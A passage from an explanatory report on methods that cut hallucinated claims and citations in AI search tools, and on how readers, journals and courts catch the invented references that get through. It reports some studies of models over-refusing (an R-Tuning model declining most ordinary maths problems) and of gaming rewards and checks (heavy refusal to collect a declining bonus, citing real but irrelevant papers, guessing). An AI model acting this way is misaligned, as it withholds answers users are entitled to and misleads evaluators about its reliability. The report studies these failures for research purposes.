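AtomCite follows a similar policy. It corrects the page number if a nearby page supports the claim, deletes the claim if it finds no support, and keeps but flags the claim if the text and image of the cited page clearly conflict. On a test set in which 34.3% of citations were correct, AtomCite raised that share to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. An adapted version of RARR reached 36.8%, partly because it edits the text and never changes the page number. CiteFix, which can replace citations but not delete claims, reached 50.3%.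 The improvement would be smaller for answers that started with fewer errors.

Letting a model revise a whole report is riskier. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that 68% of the reports from the Sonar deep research agent had no citations left after the agent reflected on and revised its draft. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims per report when revising. It is safer to change only the flagged claims and then rerun the verifier.

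Some errors are easier to prevent before the report is written. In AI-Q, an open-source agent from Nvidia, a small model writes research notes and a stronger model turns them into a report. Hirsch and colleagues found a factual or citation mistake in 71% of the sentences they sampled from the notes, but in only 4% of the passages copied from single documents. When they gave the stronger model the copied passages instead of the notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%.

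A prompt instruction not to use uncited information worked just as well as the structural change, raising the share to 69.6%. The test covered only 50 questions, and each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so both gains could be partly due to chance. Still, it is one of the few direct comparisons of an instruction with a structural change in a deep research agent.

### When the writer and the verifier make the same mistakes

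A verifier is less useful if it tends to accept the errors the writer makes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 37 open models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers. (In the invented case above, that gain is 98.2% − 90%, or 8.2 percentage points.) The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

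In those tests, the verifier had to work out the answer itself, so it could repeat the writer's faulty reasoning. A citation verifier has the source in front of it, so shared gaps in memory should matter less. Qian and colleagues' results suggest that they do matter less. Claude's detection rate was 4 to 6 percentage points lower on errors by Claude models, while GPT's was no lower on errors by GPT models.

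The figures in *OpenBioRQ* show a similar pattern in a small sample. Two judges, a GLM model and Claude Opus, assessed citations by three models. The GLM judge rejected more citations than Opus did for Qwen (20.2% vs. 13.0%) and DeepSeek (13.1% vs. 7.6%), but fewer for GLM-5.1 (56.7% vs. 64.9%). This could be bias toward its own model family, but the difference for GLM-5.1 is about eight citations out of 97.

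How much a model favours its own work seems to depend on the type of judgement. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to answers from their own families when they graded quality. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical images and found that they tended to accept their own wrong answers, which a general preference for their own work could not fully explain. By contrast, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models had little or no bias against corrections to their own drafts that a program had confirmed as right. A verifier that has to point to a sentence on the page is probably less prone to bias than one that gives a general impression.

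Using a different model family is still a sensible precaution, because a second check helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. In the invented case, a second verifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would reduce the 15 remaining errors to about two, while deleting another 81 good claims. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would change nothing.

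### Pages the verifier cannot read

A paywall may leave the verifier with only a title or an abstract. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, tells its judge to count a source as supporting a claim if only the title is available and it suggests that the paper is relevant. This rule avoids penalising agents for paywalls, but it would also accept a claim when the model knew the paper's title and invented its findings. Rejecting every unreadable source would remove many good claims. A separate "could not check" verdict avoids both problems and shows the reader which claims were not verified.

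A verifier can wrongly reject claims that cite a PDF, even when it can download the file. Anthropic's citation feature can't cite images, or scanned PDFs that contain no extractable text. Other systems use software to read the text from a scan, but it may miss stamps, handwriting or the layout of a table. In Qian and colleagues' test, a verifier that relied on such text rejected 44% to 49% of a sample of correct claims. AtomCite, which also used the page image, rejected 5% to 12%. It costs two to three times as much as a text-only check, but the extra cost is worthwhile if the alternative is to delete nearly half of the correct claims from scanned documents.

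### When the source is wrong

The newspaper's false visitor count passes both a quotation check and an entailment check. *Dr.Credit* uses a checking prompt that instructs the model to ignore the source's authority. This keeps the verdict simple, but someone else then has to decide whether the source is trustworthy.

A search for new evidence might find the museum's annual report, with its figure of 140,000, and the verifier could then correct the claim and replace the citation. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an agent that does this for reports built from misleading pages. The agent searches for independent evidence on each important claim. It keeps the claims that the evidence supports, corrects those that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

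That agent searches the same collection that misled the writer, as a verifier on the open web usually would. If three travel sites have copied the newspaper's figure, a search will return four pages that agree and perhaps one that doesn't, so counting pages would favour the wrong number. The verifier has to recognise that the copies are not independent and that the museum is better placed to know its own attendance. Developers have little evidence of how well verifiers do this, since *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

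## Withholding uncertain answers, and training models to do so

If a verifier finds no support for an answer and another search finds none either, the system should decline to answer. Leading models differ widely in how often they decline on their own. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions closed-book. In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

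This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, while another gets 20 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 56. The first has a rate of 60% and the second a rate of 30%, yet the second gives more false answers and far fewer right ones. Readers need both the published rates and the models' accuracy to tell which model gives the fewest false answers.

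To make a system withhold uncertain answers more reliably, a developer can add a separate check on the model's answers, as Hintsanen did. A company that trains its own model can also change what the training rewards.

### Is there enough evidence to answer?

A gate can check the retrieved text before the model answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

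A sufficiency classifier needs only the question and the text, without the claim that an entailment check would test. Used as the classifier, Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A smaller and cheaper model matched them in 88%.

Suppose someone asks when the director of the Ellery Maritime Museum took office, and none of the retrieved pages gives a date. The classifier should label the text insufficient, and the software can then search again or decline to answer. This check would not stop the newspaper's false visitor count, because text that contains a wrong answer counts as sufficient.

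Such a gate is useful because retrieved text seems to make models less likely to decline a question. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Fewer refusals are desirable when the text contains the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when it didn't.

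The models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text, so blocking all of those questions would withhold many correct answers. Sometimes the models had learned the missing fact in training, and sometimes they had an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the classifier's output with the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model used both to predict the risk of error, and the system declined to answer when that risk was too high.

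The combination raised accuracy among the answered questions by up to about 10 percentage points compared with using the model's estimate alone. The gain depended on the model and the questions, and Google's Gemma 27B showed no gain on the hardest set. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may evaluate their own answers better.

### Comparing the meaning of several answers

Another kind of gate compares several answers to the same question, as Kalai and colleagues' software did with two. It has to compare meanings and not words, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generate ten answers and put two of them in the same group if each implies the other. They then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simplest version, if *p*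 is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

−Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. The gate declines when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

In tests on 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right answer about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a disagreement, the figure was 69%. The tests used early open models, such as Llama 2.

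The software can also group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

The software splits a longer text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and asks the model each question several times. For example, a claim that the museum opened in 1974 becomes "When did the museum open?" If the model answers 1968, 1974 and 1981, the date in the text is probably a guess.

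### Why confident errors pass

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. If a model gives the same answer ten times, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

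A model can be consistently wrong because its training data repeated a common misconception, but also when it has stored the right answer. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors of the second kind in small models. These errors recurred across different prompts more consistently than other hallucinations, and methods that reduced hallucinations well on average did disproportionately badly on them. A detector that the researchers trained specifically on such errors did better, but only by 1% to 5%.

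Web search can also cause a model to repeat the same wrong answer. If the software gives the model the same three-year-old article each time, the model may name the museum's former director ten times out of ten. Hintsanen's gate let through answers based on contradictory sources for much the same reason. Repeating the search along with the answer might bring up a better page, but it costs more, and similar queries tend to return similar results. A gate based on agreement therefore works best alongside a check of the source, which can catch an error even if the model repeats it every time.

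### Setting the cutoff

Entropy and confidence are only scores, and someone has to decide which scores are good enough. Conformal methods choose the cutoff from a set of checked examples, called the calibration set, in a way that keeps the error rate below a target. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply this to the claims within an answer. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of answers to contain a false claim:

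1. The developer collects 99 answers to typical questions, and people mark every claim in them as true or false.
2. Software gives each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five fresh answers repeat it.
3. For each answer, the software finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. If the claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the one at 0.6 is false, the cutoff has to be just above 0.6. (This also removes the true claim at 0.3.)
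4. The software sorts the 99 cutoffs from smallest to largest and takes the 90th.
5. From then on, it deletes every claim that scores below that cutoff.

For *n* calibration answers and an error target of *α*, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

A new answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, though it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the cutoffs are ranked. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the chosen cutoff, and the software removes every false claim, so the chance of an answer without a false claim is at least 90%. With 99 calibration answers, the strictest target this method can meet is a 1% chance that an answer contains a false claim, which requires the largest of the 99 cutoffs.

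The guarantee covers whole answers, so it is much stronger than a 10% error rate per claim. But it is an average over all questions, so the system could meet the target while succeeding on 99% of questions about famous museums and 70% of those about obscure ones. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the success rate with any one small set can fall below the target. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on only 25 answers at a time, the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across sets.

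The method only deletes claims, so how many true claims it loses depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Roughly a quarter of the biographies GPT-4 wrote without search originally contained no false claims. Raising this to about 80% meant deleting around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, raising the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points meant deleting a quarter of the claims.

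At strict targets, the method may remove every claim from an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested it on models that had suitable reference text in the prompt. They point out that an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. A developer could therefore meet the target while many users receive nothing, so they also report the share of answers that keep at least one claim. They found that small entailment models scored the claims as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

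### When new questions differ from the old ones

The proof applies only when the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions. Suppose the 90th cutoff, from a set of questions about well-known museums, is 0.7. Users then start to ask about small museums that have just opened, and 30% of the answers contain a false claim that scores above 0.7. The error rate is now 30%, and the software gives no warning because it uses only the scores.

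Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee did fail, both when the questions changed and when they added distracting material. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies conformal methods to retrieved evidence, concludes that the method must be recalibrated when the questions change, that a failed search undermines its basic assumption, and that raising the cutoff cannot make up for an unreliable score.

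These conditions are hard to meet on the open web, where the questions and search results change with the news, so a developer would have to keep checking fresh samples by hand and recalculating the cutoff. The method suits a stable task better, such as answering questions about a fixed set of company documents.

### How ordinary training discourages "I don't know"

A gate that withholds uncertain answers leaves the model itself unchanged, so it has to keep blocking the same guesses. Training can make the model guess less often. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But if the score depends only on correctness, this can undo any tendency the model had to decline when uncertain.

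Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, measured the effect on a search agent. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a version that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. Both received an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts out of 80 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
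|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 41 | 36 | 3 |

The trained agent gave eight more right answers, but four more wrong ones. The instruction was the same in both cases, so training had weakened the instruction's effect. With only 80 questions, the rise in wrong answers could be due to chance, but the drop in refusals from 15 to 3 is too large to be explained by chance.

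In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw an even sharper drop in refusals when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with one point for a right answer and minus one for anything else, including a refusal. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, the trained model declined to answer about 0.2% of the time when given retrieved documents. The experiment directly supports part of the argument by Kalai and colleagues that scoring refusals as errors teaches models to guess.

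### Scoring a refusal separately

TruthRL gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. Suppose the model attempts a question four times, giving two wrong answers and two refusals. Training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Under the two-way score, which also gives refusals minus one, all four attempts equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way score, the average is −0.5 and the refusals are above it, so the model becomes more likely to decline that question.

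If three attempts are right and one is a refusal, the average score is 0.75 and the refusal falls below it. In general, a refusal scores above the average only when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The model therefore learns to decline questions that it would get wrong more than half the time.

| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
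| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way score | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way score | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-way score gives about four fewer right answers per 100 questions than the one trained with the two-way score, but also 20 fewer wrong ones. Compared with the original model, it gives more right answers and fewer than half as many wrong ones. The rate of guessing, calculated as in AA-Omniscience, falls from 85% to 45%.

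The TruthRL model's refusals were also mostly appropriate. On a subset of questions that almost none of the trained models could answer, it declined 84.5%, while some of the others gave wrong answers nearly every time. The improvement held on three question sets that the researchers had not used in training. Averaged over all four sets, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

This kind of training can go badly wrong, as it did with an older approach called R-Tuning. The researchers found training questions that the model failed to answer in 256 attempts, labelled them "I don't know" and trained the model to imitate the labels. The resulting model declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and got only 2.4% right. The TruthRL model got 84.6% of the same problems right, slightly more than the original model. Imitating fixed labels apparently taught the model to decline questions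 in general, whereas training with the three-way score kept comparing refusals with the model's current answers.

### Choosing how cautious the model should be

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If declining earns *d* points, answering scores higher on average than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *d*)/2. The last two columns of the table give each trained model's score per 100 questions, with a penalty of one or three points for a wrong answer.

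| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined | One-point penalty | Three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The researchers recommend a reward of zero, which scored best on their own measure. But that measure subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and a zero reward trains the model to optimise for that same scoring. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the model trained with the half-point reward scores higher.

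A company that uses this method must choose a level of caution before it knows what people will ask. A gate is more flexible because a developer can set a different cutoff for each product.

### When declining pays too well

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also stop it from learning. Search agents are especially prone to this because answering a hard question may take several searches, while saying "I don't know" takes none. Liu and colleagues therefore give half a point for declining only if none of the model's eight attempts at the question is right. Early in training, they mostly withhold this half point so that the model first learns to search. Later, they withhold it when the attempts at a question give many different answers, since the model may still be exploring.

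They compared this scheme with simpler ones on Qwen2.5-3B, averaging the results over four sets of questions that each require several linked facts:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0.0% |
| Limited bonus for declining (BAPO) | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| Fixed bonus for every refusal | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% |

The limited bonus turned about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions into refusals, with almost no loss of right answers. The fixed bonus prevented another 22 wrong answers but lost 14 right ones. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model collects the reward without doing what the designers wanted. That judgement depends partly on how serious a wrong answer is. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the model with the fixed bonus would score 14 points and BAPO only 6. The stronger objection is that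 the fixed bonus held back the model's progress on questions it could have learned to answer.

Most of BAPO's refusals were reasonable. The researchers took the questions that the 7-billion-parameter model declined and gave them to a version trained only to answer correctly. That version got 76.7% of them wrong in all five attempts. It answered the other 23.3% correctly at least once, so up to about a quarter of the refusals may have been unnecessary. The true share is probably lower, because one success in five attempts doesn't mean that a single answer would have been reliable.

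### Rewarding answers that no source contradicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use web pages to decide the reward. Before training, they collect up to ten pages for each question. A second model then compares each complete answer with the most relevant passages. The answer gets one point if the second model finds no contradiction, and zero otherwise.

They trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it without search. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The model declined 55.2% of the questions, and its right answers fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When they made it answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before the training, so it had evidently kept its knowledge and was withholding more of its guesses.

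In biographies, the training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of false claims therefore fell by about three quarters.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a right answer, and a model trained only to maximize this reward would decline every question. A separate penalty prevents this by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. When the penalty was too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers.

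The checker also misses invented details that none of the pages mention, because it looks only for contradictions. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, claims that no cited page mentioned were more than twice as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. But when the researchers who trained the model instead rewarded the share of claims that the pages supported, the model learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to give vague answers. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it almost unchanged at 53.9.

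### What training can and cannot reach

Training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. Chen and colleagues relied on Qwen3 already being able to say "I don't know". A Stanford student project, Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, suggests what may happen when a model doesn't already show the behavior being trained. Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B to give real references without search. A program looked up each reference in two databases, and the penalty for an invented reference was twice the reward for a real one.

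The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the average reward rose from −1.56 to −1.31. The model could have done better by citing nothing, which would have earned −1. It still gave nearly eight references per answer, probably because it so rarely left them out that training had few such answers to reinforce. On one specialised question, it learned to cite famous papers on other subjects, because the program checked only whether a paper existed.

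This kind of training can leave the model itself unchanged. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) train a "soft prompt", a short sequence of numbers that software places before the user's question. The training first favours "I don't know", then shifts towards correct answers so that the model does not become too cautious. For Gemma 3 12B, the soft prompt contains about 1.2 million numbers, or 0.009% of the model's size. They report that it generally balanced right answers and refusals better than written instructions did. A developer could keep one soft prompt for medical questions and another for casual ones, but only for a model whose internal workings they can access.

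All the training experiments here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none tested live web search. BAPO's agents searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, received five results per query and could search at most three times. On the live web, an agent also has to handle outdated pages, blocked sites and conflicting sources, and it can almost always try another search. An agent trained on a small, clean collection may give up too early there, or trust the first page that seems to answer the question.

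## How well readers and institutions catch what is left

Errors that get past every automatic safeguard reach readers, and AI companies routinely advise readers to check important facts. Experiments suggest that checking helps, but that few people do it unless something makes them.

### Search results beside the answer

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed 560 adults in the United States nine questions each, with answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Three answers were accurate. The researchers had told the models to put a minor hallucination into another three and a major one into the rest. In the minor version of an answer about what happens if you swallow gum, the model correctly wrote that gum passes through the body, but added that it often blocks the intestines. In the major version, the gum wraps itself around the organs and causes uncontrollable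 laughter.

One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search, starting from a pre-filled query, and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Average accuracy rating | Accurate answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
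| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of false answers, and it made no significant difference whether they ran the search themselves. The gap between the average ratings of accurate answers and minor hallucinations roughly doubled, from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 when results were shown and 0.74 when people ran their own searches. Yet people still rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale on average. Missing evidence rarely explained this, because about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer.

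A mostly true answer may deserve a middling score, though. The researchers asked people to rate the whole answer, not to find the false sentence, so nobody knows how many noticed the error about blocked intestines.

People who ran their own searches were the most confident in their ratings, but they were no better at spotting hallucinations than people who were shown the results. They did rate accurate answers higher. Both groups with search results rated the model at about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 in the group without. A company that helps its users find errors may therefore lower their opinion of its product.

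### Whether people look at citations

This experiment showed people the evidence, but outside a laboratory they usually get a citation and have to decide whether to follow it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the links came from other participants' questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

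People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. According to the paper's summary, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results are more mixed. People gave lower ratings to answers with random citations than to answers with relevant ones. When people had looked at a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Irrelevant citations may therefore raise trust mainly when people don't look at them.

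Participants checked a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and 42% of participants checked at least once. These figures overstate how carefully people checked, because "checking" only meant resting the mouse on the citation to see the web address, which takes much less effort than reading the page. However, participants had nothing at stake, and someone deciding whether to take a drug might check more often.

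People who checked also trusted the answers less. Doubt may have led them to check, or checking may have caused the doubt.

A system might prompt people to check its answers by expressing uncertainty. Sohn, Hong and Park found in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that people opened the source in 30% of trials, and in 70% when the answer included "I'm not sure". But this pilot had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people accepted about 99% of unchecked answers with an unrelated source and only 62% of those with a matching one, although nobody could tell the two apart without opening the source. The idea deserves a larger trial, preferably with a model that expresses doubt only when there is reason for it.

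### Invented references in published science

Scientific papers should be a better test of human review, since editors and expert reviewers read them before publication. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched large databases of academic work for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers.

In automated reference checks, some titles that match nothing belong to real works, and these false alarms can far outnumber the invented references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the references in its sample could not be found, but its re-audit showed that none of them was fabricated. To allow for these false alarms, Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured the share of unmatched titles before language models were widely used, and counted only the later increase as invented references. This gives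 an estimate for the whole literature but can't show whether any particular reference is invented.

By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv, two preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. It was 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections for 2025, assuming the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample.

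A stricter audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references. It identified 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. By contrast, the 0.27% rate would mean about one fabricated reference for every seven papers, since papers in the PubMed Central sample averaged 51 references.

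The *Lancet* audit could verify only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and many invented references probably have neither, so its count is close to a minimum. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that the share of unmatched real references would otherwise have stayed constant. Both audits found a steep rise, and the true number probably lies between the two.

Moderators and journals caught only a small share of invented references. arXiv's moderators reject some submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate, using data on 30,981 rejected manuscripts, that 78.8% of invented references got through moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to journal publication, and report that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The 85.3% figure may be somewhat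 too high, because some unmatched references are real and a journal has no reason to remove them.

The most influential tenth of journals had much lower rates of invented references, but across the broad middle range the rate was not clearly related to a journal's influence. Papers with more authors had fewer invented references. This may be because co-authors catch one another's errors, or because people who work alone rely more on AI.

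### Why reviewers miss them

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined the 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Many reviewers at these conferences study language models for a living. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 of the papers, and the researchers then looked up those references by hand.

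They found 295 papers with at least one reference that apparently did not exist, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half came from EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, where 3.7% of papers had one. The real number is probably higher, because the software checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences.

About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, in lists that typically had about 40. A reviewer would have to know the research area very well or look up every entry to notice one, and reviewers already have too many papers and too little time. Dedicated checks find more than reviewers do. Badalova and Mayr report that the final checks for ACL 2026 found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

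An invented reference doesn't prove that the paper's author used a language model. Authors also copy entries from Google Scholar and reference managers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist but appear in papers' reference lists. For this reason, Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties and recommend giving authors tools to check their papers before submission.

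### Consultants and courts

Business reports have no outside reviewers, so errors can stay public for months. KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. By then, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all said the report's descriptions of their AI systems were wrong, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

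GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 45 citations in KPMG's report. Five led to real sources, 28 combined real names with altered titles and invented details, and 12 were too vague to verify, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. The report also said that a chatbot at the airline Emirates changed passengers' bookings, which the chatbot could not do. Some of the false claims had turned up in ChatGPT and Gemini by the time KPMG withdrew the report. In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar problems in several reports from PwC, another large consultancy.

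Courts are better placed to catch invented sources, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up the cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that most entries involve invented citations, but he also includes other AI-generated arguments and a few cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

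New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total very large. But he can count only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Some errors may also have become harder to notice, because someone has to read the cited ruling to catch a false quotation or a misstatement of law. A US appeals court said in February that the problem now often takes these forms (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

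Counts for Britain depend heavily on the definition. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), journalists found at least 25 cases from 2026 in the published judgments of England and Wales. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. But the 25 also include other misuse of AI, such as a police officer having Microsoft's Copilot write a "tear-jerking" victim statement. Lee, a barrister, had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases by October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

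### Whether the model had searched

These records rarely show whether search was on. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people whose filings contained hallucinations had most often used chatbots, but a chatbot may answer with or without searching. In one exception, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted by the blogger guestposter in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. InternetUA also attributes the errors in the KPMG report to an AI search tool, saying that the tool tried too hard to find examples of AI agents.

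Invented references in the scientific literature began their steepest rise in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents may explain the delay. However, OpenAI introduced its search prototype only in July 2024, and papers take months to write, so wider use of ordinary chatbots is at least as likely to explain the start of the rise.

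The counts therefore can't show how often search-augmented models make errors. Tools that retrieve documents before answering can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Rules on checking and rules on disclosure

Some institutions require people to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to check their sources. Only the second requirement directly addresses invented references, because a lawyer can truthfully disclose that ChatGPT helped with a filing and still cite a case that doesn't exist.

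UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they rely on "exist and are accurately cited". This covers invented cases and probably also covers false quotations. Whether it covers a real, correctly quoted case that does not support the argument will depend on how judges interpret "accurately".

Badalova and Mayr cite ACL's statement on rejecting papers with hallucinated references without review, and a report in *Nature* that researchers who use such references face a ban from arXiv. These penalties give authors a reason to check every reference, including those they copied from a colleague. But someone has to confirm each violation by hand, because checking programs also flag many sound references. When Badalova and Mayr tried five programs on 104 references, each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53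 of the 71 sound ones.

Many journals instead rely on authors to disclose their use of AI. A study published in March 2026, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite, concluded that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the growth of AI-assisted writing. That finding does not show whether the references in such writing are real.

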